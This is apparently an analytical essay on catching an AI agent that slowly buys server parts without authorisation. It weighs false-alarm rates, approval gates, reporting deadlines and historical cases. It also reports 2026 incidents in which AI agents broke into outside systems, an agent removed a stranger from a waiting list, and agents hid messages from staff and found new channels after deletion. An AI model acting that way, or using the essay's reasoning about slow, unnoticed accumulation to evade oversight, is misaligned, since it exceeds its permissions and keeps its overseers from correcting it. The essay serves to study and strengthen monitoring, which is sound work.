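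The hospitals and the bank have the same false-alarm rate, yet four in five hospital alerts reflect more than chance, while only one in 1,001 of the bank's alarms is genuine. This is because unusual death rates are fairly common in hospitals, whether from poor care or inaccurate records, but the bank is looking for one person in a million.

### How false alarms slow the response

The delay that false alarms cause to the genuine one depends on how many alarms the staff can clear in a day. If the bank's 1,000 false alarms are spread evenly over the 180 days of the server plan, it receives between five and six a day. A team that can clear six a day will typically deal with each within two or three days, but a team that can clear only four will fall behind. With the slower team, an alarm about the agent on day 76 would have about 118 others ahead of it and wait 30 days, which is still soon enough.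 An alarm on day 150 would have 233 ahead of it and wait 58 days, so the team would reach it four weeks after the last part arrived.

A more sensitive test can therefore increase the total delay once the team is at full capacity, because the longer queue can add more time than the earlier alarm saves.

The hospital system shows how long careful follow-up can take. Cecil and colleagues found a median of 15 weeks between a trust's deaths crossing the threshold and the letter notifying the trust. The national regulator's cases then stayed open for a median of 23 weeks. Together these come to about 266 days, one and a half times the length of the server plan. Checking an odd purchase should be far quicker than reading patients' notes, so it would probably not take this long, but the hospital figure is a warning that it could still be slow.

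Repeated alerts also received less attention. The regulator pursued 79 percent of alerts from hospitals with no recent alert for the same condition, but only 44 percent of those from hospitals that had had one within a year. This may have been reasonable, since hospitals that investigated repeated alerts reported problems in care less often. It would be a mistake when screening purchases for signs of a slow plan, because a second alarm about the same agent should count for more than the first.

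### Whether to combine records at all

A company that wants to watch its own agent has a very strong case for combining records. It owns the records, which concern its own card, and a clerk might take an hour to compare 40 orders with a repair log. The comparison doesn't involve anyone else's privacy or trade secrets. The objections become serious when a bank, a group of sellers or a government wants to combine the records of many customers.

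Cost is the easiest objection to calculate. If each of the bank's 1,001 alarms takes half an hour to check at $40 an hour, the bank spends about $20,000 to find a server worth $3,000. Supporters of combined records can answer that the same search might be worth the money if it uncovered a plan that would cost millions. That seems right, but it is a reason to combine records for a few serious purposes, not to search everyone's shopping for anything odd.

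The privacy objection is more fundamental because combined records are intrusive for the same reason they are useful. Months of purchases can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a religion that no single receipt would. Nearly all the people exposed have done nothing wrong, and 1,000 of them come under suspicion for buying ordinary things.

American courts have moved towards this objection for some kinds of data. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google, even if it covers only a short period. The police had no suspect in mind and had asked for data on every phone near a robbery. As Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* notes, such a request collects data about people whom nobody suspects. A search of a million customers'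 purchase records for anyone who seems to be building a server would do the same.

The ruling gives purchase records less protection than this comparison suggests. Under the American third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a business. The Court declined to apply the doctrine to location data, partly because such data differ in kind from bank records. The Fourth Amendment also restricts governments, not banks that examine their own customers' payments. Even so, National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* argues that the decision gives businesses stronger grounds to resist broad government demands for digital records.

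Page's test needs very little data, which is a good privacy argument for combined records. The watcher updates a customer's score using only the old score and the new order, and can then delete the order. For most customers the score keeps returning to zero, and no history of their shopping has to exist. But whoever investigates an alarm needs the orders to see whether it is false. If they had been deleted, the investigator would have to contact the customer, and 1,000 false alarms would mean troubling 1,000 innocent people.

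Sellers also have reason to object because records of who buys what, at what price and how often are valuable to their rivals. Here too, they could share scores instead of orders. Halme and Koivunen describe a test in which each data source calculates its own cumulative sum and a central monitor only adds up the results. Each shop would send one number per customer and keep its prices and sales private, although the shops would still need a way to tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

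Adding up shops' scores, rather than combining their records, preserves more secrecy but makes detection less reliable. It works when each shop's own orders contain some evidence. If one shop sells only cases and another only main boards, a builder's order looks normal at both, so their scores add up to zero.

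## Three historical cases of slow acquisition

The clerks, banks and shops in these calculations are imaginary, and their chances of noticing anything are guesses. Three real cases give some idea of how watchers behave when a plan takes months. Norway's security service received a list that included the attacker's name before the attacks of 22 July 2011, but nobody followed it up. In October 2003, officials diverted the cargo ship BBC China because they knew it was carrying parts for Libya's nuclear programme. Over several months in 1992, a Russian engineer stole nuclear material from his plant, and the police caught him while looking for something else.

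| | Norway, 2010–11 | BBC China, 2003 | Podolsk, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did acquisition take? | At least six months | Several years, in many shipments | Three and a half to five months |
| Who could have noticed? | Customs, the post office, sellers, the security service | Intelligence services, the shipping company, ports | Colleagues, guards, the plant's accountants |
| Who did? | A customs official, who noticed a seller but not the plan | American and British intelligence | Nobody at the plant |
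| Could they act in time? | Yes, if anyone had recognised the plan | Yes, with less than two days to spare | The police did, by chance, after the thefts had ended |

### The list of 41 names

In autumn 2010, Norwegian customs joined an international project to monitor trade in goods that bomb-makers could use. The project tracked exports, but the Norwegians chose to monitor imports too. *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortinget, Den særskilte komite* (2011), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Finansdepartementet), describes how this led to the attacker's name. A customs official saw that a private citizen had imported one of the goods, identified the foreign company that had sold it, and searched a state register for payments to that company from people in Norway. The search found 41 people, including the future attacker, who had paid 121 kroner (about $20) on 22 November. The register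 did not show what the payment was for. On 3 December, 11 days after the payment, the official emailed the list to the Police Security Service (PST).

PST's evaluation of its own work describes what happened next. Staff looked up the importer the same day and found nothing, but nobody looked up the 41 names. The email reached the archive on 10 March 2011. PST closed the matter on 5 May under a code that meant no action, 78 days before the attacker killed 77 people.

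PST had been slow to decide who should handle such emails. It gave customs a contact only on 24 November, and it had no rules for what the contact should do with the information. It did not settle which section was responsible until late April.

This was not yet a detection by the IAEA's definition, because nobody had checked whether the warning pointed to a real threat. The list showed only that 41 people had sent money to a company that sold legal goods.

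PST later worked out what a check would have found. Police records mentioned 22 of the 41 people. Three had some known link to explosives, and a few others owned many guns or had a conviction for violence. The attacker had minor offences from the 1990s and legally owned two rifles. PST concluded that it would have looked more closely at fewer than ten people, and he would not have been among them.

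The service had an interest in reaching that answer. The 22 July Commission (2012), an independent inquiry with access to classified files, was more critical. It found that PST's routines for handling tips were weak. Customs had passed on concerns from the post office and the civil protection directorate, and PST did not connect them. The Commission concluded that PST could have become aware of the attacker before July if it had worked better and looked more widely, but it saw no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks. The two inquiries therefore disagree about whether PST could have found him, and neither claims that finding him would have been enough to stop the attacks.

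Later events suggest the list deserved attention. After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people, mostly because they had dealt with companies the attacker had been in touch with, and 29 of them were on the December list. PST became concerned about 12 people. The two who worried it most had both been on that list, and one of them ended up in custody. A careful check in December might therefore have led PST to a different suspect but not to the attacker.

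PST held the list for 231 days, so even a three-month investigation could have started as late as 23 April. A later start would have meant clearing more innocent people, because the number who had paid the company grew to 62 by late April and 76 by 22 July. But the attacker also became more conspicuous. At New Year he was living with his mother in Oslo, and PST doubts that an interview would have revealed anything. By May he was making explosives on a farm, where PST thinks a visit would have been more likely to reveal something. PST also thinks the seller might have reported him over a purchase he made that month, if the service had asked sellers to report odd-seeming customers.

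The law made it harder to combine what different agencies knew. According to the Commission, a customs officer needed stronger suspicion to tell PST about a disturbing find in someone's luggage than PST needed to use a listening device.

The 22 July Commission was more confident about a measure that did not depend on anyone noticing the purchases. The government decided in 2004 to secure its Oslo offices against attack, but the street outside was still open seven years later. According to the Commission's *Rapport fra 22. juli-kommisjonen* (2012), the project's leader was convinced that intelligence would reveal any threat in time to raise security. He was counting on an attacker's preparation time much as others count on shipping delays, but the warning never came. The Commission found that the measures already adopted could have prevented the attack on the offices if the government had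 carried them out effectively.

### A cargo that somebody knew about

The case of the freighter BBC China shows that a delay can matter when someone is watching the shipment. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) reports that American and British intelligence discovered in late September 2003 that the ship, bound for Libya from Dubai, was carrying thousands of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

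The intelligence services had the information but no control over the ship. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the jurisdiction of the country where it is registered, which in this case was Antigua and Barbuda. It was easier to go through the ship's German owner. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that the Americans and British informed the German authorities, and that the company, which officials described as extremely cooperative, agreed to help. Shortly after the ship left the Suez Canal, it changed course for southern Italy under US Navy escort, and officials boarded it there in early October.

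In this case, the people who noticed the problem quickly found an owner who could redirect the ship. By contrast, the French pilots who escorted flight ET-702 had no authority to stop it over Switzerland.

The response took between a few days and two weeks. According to HeraldNet, the ship was less than two days from docking in Libya, where neither the owner nor the German government could have got the parts back. If the voyage had been two days shorter or the response two days slower, the parts would probably have arrived. The timing may have been less tight than this suggests, since officials may have preferred to wait until the ship was near a friendly port.

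American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 16-country programme to stop such shipments. Arms Control Today's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* rejected that claim, and Arms Control Wonk's *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (2005) accused the administration of playing "a bit fast and loose" with the facts. If the critics are right, the response depended on a few governments and one willing company, which is less reassuring than a standing arrangement because the next company might refuse.

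According to an IAEA report quoted in a Reuters story in Business Recorder, more centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, missed by the authorities that had seized the BBC China's cargo. Both shipments spent time in transit to the same buyer, but the authorities were watching only one of them. The comparison is a rough test of premise 2, that delay stops nothing by itself. The missed parts did little harm, because Libya had by then renounced its weapons programmes and it quickly disclosed the delivery.

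Even the seizure stopped only a small part of Libya's plan. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the full enrichment plant needed about a million parts, so the several thousand seized were less than 1 percent. The seized parts were the fourth shipment from the same factory in Malaysia. Libya gave up the plan in December 2003.

The seizure may have helped bring that about, which would make this the only one of the three cases with any sign of deterrence. Libya had learned that its suppliers were under surveillance, so it had reason to expect further losses. The Bush administration believed the seizure sped up Libya's cooperation. But secret talks had begun six months earlier, and the administration had a political interest in the claim, so it is hard to say how much difference the seizure made.

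### Small thefts and a chance arrest

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) call his thefts the first case in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons, and say they took place over five months in 1992. In a 1996 Frontline interview titled *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong), he said they took three and a half months.

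The plant's accounts allowed for some material to be lost in processing, and Smirnov's thefts stayed within that allowance. He also did much of the accounting. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that his job included weighing and recording the material. Nobody searched his bag, and the exits had no detectors. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and he told Frontline that no colleague would have thought of suspecting him.

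Even an annual total, the usual check against protracted diversion, might not have exposed the thefts, because an allowance for losses recurs every month and does not cancel out like the counting errors in the printer-paper example. The plant needed someone other than Smirnov to measure how much its process actually lost.

Premise 1, that waiting does the planner little harm, applies less well to Smirnov than to an agent. He stopped partly because he had reached the amount he wanted, but he also said that his nerves were failing and that he could not bear to keep the material at home any longer. He had no buyer, so he earned nothing by reaching that amount.

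In October he set off for Moscow to look for one. At the station he met some neighbours, whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from their workplace. Officers stopped the whole group and searched Smirnov's luggage too. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says instead that the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from the plant. In both versions the police found the nuclear material by accident.

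A plan that nobody is looking for therefore still risks being discovered by chance, and the risk grows with time. For example, a company might discover the server because an accountant checking someone else's expenses opens the wrong statement. One arrest is not enough to estimate this risk. If it were 0.1 percent a day, it would stop about as many plans as the inattentive but fast company does.

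Smirnov's arrest also came after the thefts were over. It prevented the sale, but someone who wanted the material for himself would already have had it.

Only luck revealed this theft, so others like it may have gone undiscovered and be missing from the known counts. Potter and Sokova count nine more trafficking incidents involving weapons-usable material between then and June 1995. In a review quoted by PBS, a Russian prosecutor mentions about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft in four years and warns that more thefts remained possible.

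### Whether longer preparation leads to failure

Three cases cannot show how often slow plans fail. The largest body of evidence on that comes from terrorism, where researchers can reconstruct preparations from court records. *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), from START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, examined 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. Its data include the time between the first identified act of preparation and the planned date of the attack for 262 of them.

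| Length of preparation | Plots | Fully or partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 days | 60 | 83% |
| 22 to 90 days | 47 | 66% |
| 91 to 120 days | 16 | 38% |
| Over 120 days | 139 | 60% |

Plots with longer preparation failed more often, but the relationship is uneven. The low success rate for 91 to 120 days comes from only 16 plots, six of which succeeded, so the higher rate after four months may be due to chance. Of the plots prepared in 90 days or less, 76 percent succeeded, compared with 57 percent of those that took longer. More than half of all the plots took over four months, and most of those still succeeded.

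The number of preparatory acts, such as meetings and purchases, made a bigger difference. Among the 342 plots for which START could count these acts, the success rate was 68 percent with no more than two known acts, 61 percent with three to five, 54 percent with six to ten, and 23 percent with more than ten. If this reflects cause and effect, acting adds more risk than waiting between acts, and an agent that must place 40 orders could not avoid much of that risk by placing them slowly.

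The cause is uncertain, however. START took most of the acts from criminal charges, and prosecutors may document more of them when police have watched a plot for months before stopping it. In that case, failure would explain the long list of known acts, rather than the reverse. Complicated plans also fail without police intervention. According to a summary from IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, 56 percent of the most sophisticated attacks involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15 percent of the least sophisticated, and sophisticated attacks failed more often. START's "unsuccessful" category includes cancelled plots and devices that did not work, so its failure rates are higher than detection rates.

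People who acted alone succeeded 50 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for groups of four or more. This contradicts the common view that lone attackers are harder to catch, but START found the same pattern in an earlier comparison. One possible explanation, described as "largely conjecture", is that a lone planner has to do everything himself, while a group can divide the tasks so that no member attracts much attention. A single agent buying every part on one card is in the same position as the lone planner.

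### The plans that left no record

All these figures have a selection problem because they omit people who start preparing, lose interest or become frightened, and tell nobody. START includes some cancelled plots, but only those the authorities learned about.

Plans missing from the records could change the results considerably. Of the 139 plots that took over four months, 83 succeeded, or 60 percent. If another 60 people had prepared for that long and quietly given up, the success rate would be 42 percent. Long plans probably lose more people this way, because a planner has more time to change his mind. The records may therefore understate how much a delay discourages people.

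Records of thefts and purchases can also omit successful plans. A bombing is hard to miss, but if Smirnov had found a discreet buyer, his theft might never have been recorded. A study of known thefts would then overstate how often slow plans fail. Whether the known cases overstate or understate failure depends on whether abandoned plans or unnoticed successes are more common, and nobody knows which.

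Statistical corrections can address part of the problem. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, adjusted for plots whose full length was unknown and for plots the data would tend to miss because of their timing. He estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average, that 95 percent lasted between 33 and 750 days, and that about three had been in progress at any moment since September 2001. Those figures imply roughly four new plots a year.

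Kaplan's estimate is longer than that of an earlier study by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, which found that preparations generally began less than six months before an attack. The difference may partly reflect the groups studied, since the agency found longer planning among international terrorists. Kaplan's corrections make his estimate the better guide to how long jihadi plots last, but no correction can show how many people dropped a plan they had never mentioned to anyone.

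### What changes when the planner's actions are logged

An AI agent could leave evidence of an abandoned plan. Suppose the server agent drafts its list of 40 parts, orders two fans, and gives up when a manager announces a review of card spending. If the company's software logs what the agent writes and does, the log will contain the list, the orders and perhaps a note about why the agent stopped. A company could start to measure deterrence, which Sandia's slides called impossible, by comparing many such logs from before and after it introduced a review. It would have to be cautious about the agent's stated reasons, which might not be the real ones.

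A log can also contain evidence of intention. PST points out that a lone attacker has no conversations with accomplices for a security service to discover. An agent that waits for parcels between sessions, however, has to write down enough of its plan to continue, so a long plan creates evidence that a quick one might not. Even if each note were as uninformative as "order next part on Tuesday", 40 of them beside 40 orders would be easier to interpret than a payment of 121 kroner. Finding out what that payment was for could have required help from a foreign government, but a company can open its own agent's order in seconds.

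Software also faces different background risks from a person, who might run into neighbours at a railway station. It can lose its access when a card expires, or an engineer investigating an unrelated fault can discover it in the log.

The Norwegian list shows why logs alone are not enough. It reached the right organisation within 11 days, then sat for five months because nobody was assigned to check the names. A busy agent may produce thousands of log entries a day, and a fan order is as easy to miss among them as the attacker's name was among the other 40. The ordering software should write the log automatically, where the agent cannot edit it, so that the agent does not keep its own accounts as Smirnov did. The company should also decide in advance who reads the log.

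## Who checks an AI agent's orders, and how fast they act

Once a company has decided who reads its agent's log, it must decide what happens to orders that person hasn't read yet. Under an objection window, an order goes through after a set time unless someone objects, while under an approval gate it waits until someone approves it, however long that takes.

A shipping delay gives people time to object to an order, though nobody designed it for that purpose. The fan will arrive on day 5 unless someone at the company notices the order and reaches the seller in time.

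### When nobody looks

The table shows what happens to a fan ordered without authorisation under each arrangement. The company needs two days to cancel an order that the shop has already accepted.

| What the manager does | Five-day objection window | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | The fan arrives | The shop never gets the order |
| Refuses on day 2 | The company cancels the order in time | The shop never gets the order |
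| Refuses on day 7 | The fan is already at the front desk | The shop never gets the order |
| Approves without reading | The fan arrives | The fan arrives |

With a window, the chance of interruption depends on the length of the delay, the detection rate and the response time. None of these matters with a gate. If the manager wrongly approves an improper order with probability a, the gate stops that order with probability

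1 − a

whether delivery takes three weeks or ten minutes. A gate therefore works without any shipping delay. The agent could, for instance, rent a server from a cloud company instead of building one, and have it running within minutes. The shipping delay would then be zero and give no protection, but a gate on the company's card would work just as it does for the fan.

An approval gate can also deter an agent from trying. If the agent in the earlier example loses nothing by waiting, it gives up when the chance of interruption is above 75 percent. A manager who wrongly approves one improper order in ten would have a 90 percent chance of stopping the order for fans, so an agent that knew this would not place it.

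The last row of the table shows the weakness of a gate. If the manager wrongly approves 90 percent of improper orders, and each decision is independent, the manager still has a 98.5 percent chance of refusing at least one of the server's 40 orders. But someone who approves orders out of habit will probably approve the fortieth for the same reason as the first, so the real chance could be little more than 10 percent.

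Approval gates also take more staff time than objection windows. If the company's agents place 600 orders a month and each takes two minutes to check, the manager spends 20 hours a month on approvals, and legitimate repairs wait whenever she is on holiday. Companies will be tempted to add a timeout that lets an order through if nobody answers within 48 hours. That turns the gate into a two-day objection window, though it may still be labelled an approval in the software. A less time-consuming compromise is to let an order through automatically when it matches a logged request. If nine in ten orders match, the manager spends only two hours a month on approvals.

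AI shopping products in 2026 differ in whether anyone checks a purchase before it goes through. ChatGPT Wallet has an approval step. With Alexa for Shopping, the customer approves only a price in advance, and nobody looks at the purchase itself.

### Who could stop the fan

An order passes several parties on its way from checkout to the front desk, and each sees a different part of it.

| Watcher | What it sees | What it usually looks for | How it can stop the order |
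|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the company) | Its own instructions, the agent's log, the card statement, the box | Overspending, missing receipts | Withhold approval, cancel the order, block the card |
| Developer of the AI model | The agent's requests and answers, if the model runs on its servers | Abuse of the model | Make the model refuse, suspend the account |
| Payment firm | The amount, shop, card and time | Stolen cards, unusual spending | Decline the payment |
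| Seller | The item, the address, earlier orders from the same account | Payment fraud, restricted goods | Refuse the order, or cancel it before dispatch |
| Carrier | Weight, size, addresses | Parcels it cannot or may not deliver | Hold or return the parcel, usually when the seller asks |
| Customs | The declaration, and occasionally the contents | Unpaid duty, unsafe or illegal goods | Hold or seize the parcel |

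Only the company knows whether anyone there wanted a fan. It can also act at every stage, from refusing the order to returning the fan, but it may not check the order until the monthly card statement arrives.

The developer could in principle know more than the company does. If the agent writes its list of 40 parts on the developer's servers, the developer could read it on the first day. But it would have to find the list among a vast amount of other activity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched for past misbehaviour by its own agents, and the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A developer that looked for odd purchases on that scale would have the same trouble with false alarms as the bank with a million customers.

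The payment firm acts fastest, approving or declining within seconds, but it has little reason to decline the agent's payment for the fan, which comes from a valid card whose owner has not complained. JPMorgan Chase's block on agents stops such payments, but it also stops purchases the cardholder wants. Mastercard's credentials for business agents are more selective because the business sets the limits. If the business allows only stationery, the payment for the fan fails at checkout.

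A seller can refuse an order before anything leaves the warehouse, but it has little reason to refuse an order for a fan, and its software may not enforce its own rules. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes well past the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list, because the system did not prevent one customer from cancelling another's place.

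Carriers and customs physically handle the parcel, so they are best placed to stop it, though they have the least reason to. In the European Union, authorities check 82 of every million incoming products for compliance with the rules and reject 13, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance*. If all 40 server parts came from abroad in separate parcels and each had that chance of a check, authorities would examine at least one part in about one of every 300 servers. They would check whether the part was safe and lawful to sell, so a fan that met the standards would pass regardless of who ordered it.

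The European Commission refuses to name the country that checks least, because dishonest traders would send their goods there. As with the hidden radio tags in cars, rare checks can deter people who don't know where they are rarest.

### The instruction that the shop never sees

A shop could refuse an unauthorised order if it knew what the agent's owner had asked for, but at present it usually doesn't know. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has an order from the customer's account, and the payment service has a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

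The gap comes from the way websites let software act for people. The customer approves access once, and the agent then presents a token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works even if the customer approved access weeks ago for other purchases and today's instruction forbids buying. The shop receives only the token, while the instruction stays with the agent's provider.

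Luitel proposes sending the customer's instruction with the order. The provider first turns the customer's request into a rule that other companies' software can apply, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the customer approves the wording. The provider then signs a digital record linking the customer's account, the agent, the task and the rule. Every request includes a random reference number for the task. At checkout, the shop verifies the signature, compares the purchase with the rule and refuses the order if they conflict. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

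This is an approval gate in which a person sets a rule at the start and software applies it to each order. It avoids most of the 20 hours a month in the office example and adds almost no delay, but the rule has to be precise. A rule allowing "paper, pens and toner" would block the server agent the first time it ordered a fan. "Computer parts for repairs" would let through all 40 parts, because each is the kind of thing the company allowed. Software that looks at one order at a time would miss the same things as a clerk who does so, and premise 4 still holds unless the software also compares each order with earlier ones.

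The reference number could help with that comparison because it links the orders in a single task. But Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies taking part, because even a random number can reveal a customer's habits if it lasts. A 180-day plan would probably use many such numbers, so a shop could not connect the fan ordered in March with the power supply ordered in June, though the company running the agent could if it kept every number the agent had used.

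Payment companies have built part of this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the limits a customer approved and the information each party received. These records help settle disputes, but AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

US law is at an earlier stage. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for a user under limited, revocable permission to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop standards for verifying that permission. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies. NIST's draft paper of February 2026 starts with agents that work inside an organisation and leaves those from untrusted outside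 sources for later. The server agent belongs to the company but buys from an outside shop, so NIST's first standards might help the company control its agent without helping the shop recognise the company's limits.

Records of this kind do not stop an order on their own. They can help block one if the shop checks the rule before it accepts payment. If the company reads the record later, it has a limited time to object, and it is uncertain when somebody will look.

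### Screening before DNA ships

Companies that make DNA to order have the longest experience with screening by sellers. Those that screen check the order and the customer's identity before shipping, and they can refuse the order. Because the check happens before shipping, overnight delivery would not weaken it.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American rules on whether this check is required. Companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Executive Order 14110 then made screening a condition of federal research funding. Executive Order 14292 cancelled that requirement in mid-2025, and Epstein and colleagues describe the way forward as uncertain.

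No government had put a general screening mandate into effect by June 2026, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). IFP is an American think tank that wants such mandates, so its optimism about them should be read with some caution. The paper cites a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, and provisions in the EU's proposed Biotech Act. Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority, and New Zealand's government has introduced legislation.

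The long voluntary period shows that sellers have little incentive to run gates themselves. A company that screens orders pays for the checks, but most of the benefit goes to the public, and rivals that skip the checks have lower costs. IFP reports that responsible companies have repeatedly asked governments to impose the same duty on everyone. Sellers of computer parts would have even less reason to volunteer, because an order for a fan, unlike a DNA order, reveals almost nothing about its purpose. The company that owns the agent does not face this problem, since it gets most of the benefit from the gate it pays for.

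### Reporting deadlines and delivery times

Where the law requires sellers or banks to watch for suspicious transactions, it often sets a deadline for reporting them.

One of the shortest reporting deadlines comes from the EU's rules on explosives precursors, which are chemicals that have ordinary uses but could also go into bombs. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists 1 February 2021 as the date the rules began to apply. Sellers and online marketplaces may refuse a suspicious transaction, and they must report it within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. According to a European Parliament summary, every member state must have a contact point that is open day and night.

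American banks have much longer. Federal rules generally give them 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after first detecting the facts behind the suspicion, or 60 days if they cannot identify a suspect. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, but the proposal would not change the reporting rules, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity.

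No such duty covers cooling fans, but a five-day fan delivery can illustrate the difference between the two deadlines. Suppose a watcher becomes suspicious of the fan on day 1. Under the European deadline, the report arrives by day 2, leaving three days to stop the parcel. Under the American deadline, it may arrive as late as day 31, when the fan has been at the company for 26 days.

| Deadline for the report | Last day of suspicion that still allows a report before delivery, one fan | Same, for the 180-day plan |
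|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Day 4 | Day 179 |
| 30 days | None | Day 150 |
| 60 days | None | Day 120 |

The American deadline is therefore fairly useful against slow accumulation, though of little use against a single purchase. If a bank became suspicious at the twentieth order, around day 85, and took its full 30 days to report it, the report would still arrive more than two months before the last part.

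These deadlines run from the moment of suspicion, so they limit response time but not detection time. A seller that never becomes suspicious can let every order through and still comply. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN acknowledges in its proposal that banks cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

A report also stops nothing until someone acts on it. A European seller that refuses the order interrupts the purchase without the authorities. If it reports the buyer but ships the goods, the outcome depends on how fast an official reads the report, investigates and finds a power to use. From July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) will give banks and other firms five working days to answer questions from the national unit that receives such reports.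 A firm questioned on a Monday could wait until the next Monday to answer, two days after a parcel ordered on the first Monday had arrived. In urgent cases, the unit can demand an answer in under 24 hours.

It is hard to find out how often reports lead to action. K2 Integrity says FinCEN and law enforcement still need to be more open about how they use the reports. England's hospital regulator pursued 79 percent of first alerts, but the system produced only about 90 alerts a year. An authority that collects reports from every bank in a large country could hardly match that rate. Authorities may also be slow to investigate a prompt report, as they were with the Norwegian list of 41 names.

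### Response times in the incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during training and testing. Unlike purchases, these intrusions could succeed within hours and involved no parcel that could be intercepted. They are still the best evidence so far of how long organisations take to notice what their agents have done, tell the people affected and respond.

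The slowest well-documented case is a break-in at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reconstructed the dates from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in California) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
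| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia finds the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

Detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia. No technical obstacle explains the second delay. Schwartau normally allows two minutes for notification. OpenAI emailed a general address for tips from the public, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency found it almost 36 hours later during its daily check of the inbox. Staff began to verify it only after the weekend. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should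 have handled its response better.

Services Australia had not noticed the break-in on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Events moved faster at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, writes that detection took days, which is hard to reconcile with those dates unless the agents had been probing earlier. Either way, Hugging Face responded too late to prevent the break-in. The agents went from a first foothold to control of several systems in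 less than 13 hours, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI's own investigators did not identify a related attack inside OpenAI until 19 July. On 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, they learned that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity by then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged.

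Hugging Face could therefore interrupt the agents a week before anybody knew whose they were. Similarly, a front-desk clerk can refuse a box that nobody requested without finding out which agent ordered it. OpenAI took longer to find out about the agents, even though it was better placed to know.

OpenAI had also come close to noticing earlier. Its agents had misused its internal systems for weeks before the attack, leaving messages for one another. Axios reports that staff repairing an outage in early July deleted the messages without realising what they were, and that the agents found another way to communicate within two days. The staff had dealt with the fault but not the agents' plan, much as a manager might assume an unexplained fan was a shop's mistake, return it, and leave the agent's card active.

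Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency dates the earliest of these breaches to April, so between 91 and 120 days passed before the public learned of it. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on detection and how much on investigating and preparing the disclosure.

For a five-day parcel, only Hugging Face's two-day response would have been fast enough, and only if somebody had noticed by day 3. Even the Medicare timeline would have been fast enough to stop the server plan if it had started with the first fan, because the agent would have ordered only 21 of its 40 parts by day 92. But security staff would recognise what the Medicare agent did as improper once they saw it, whereas the first fan might not have led anyone to start counting.

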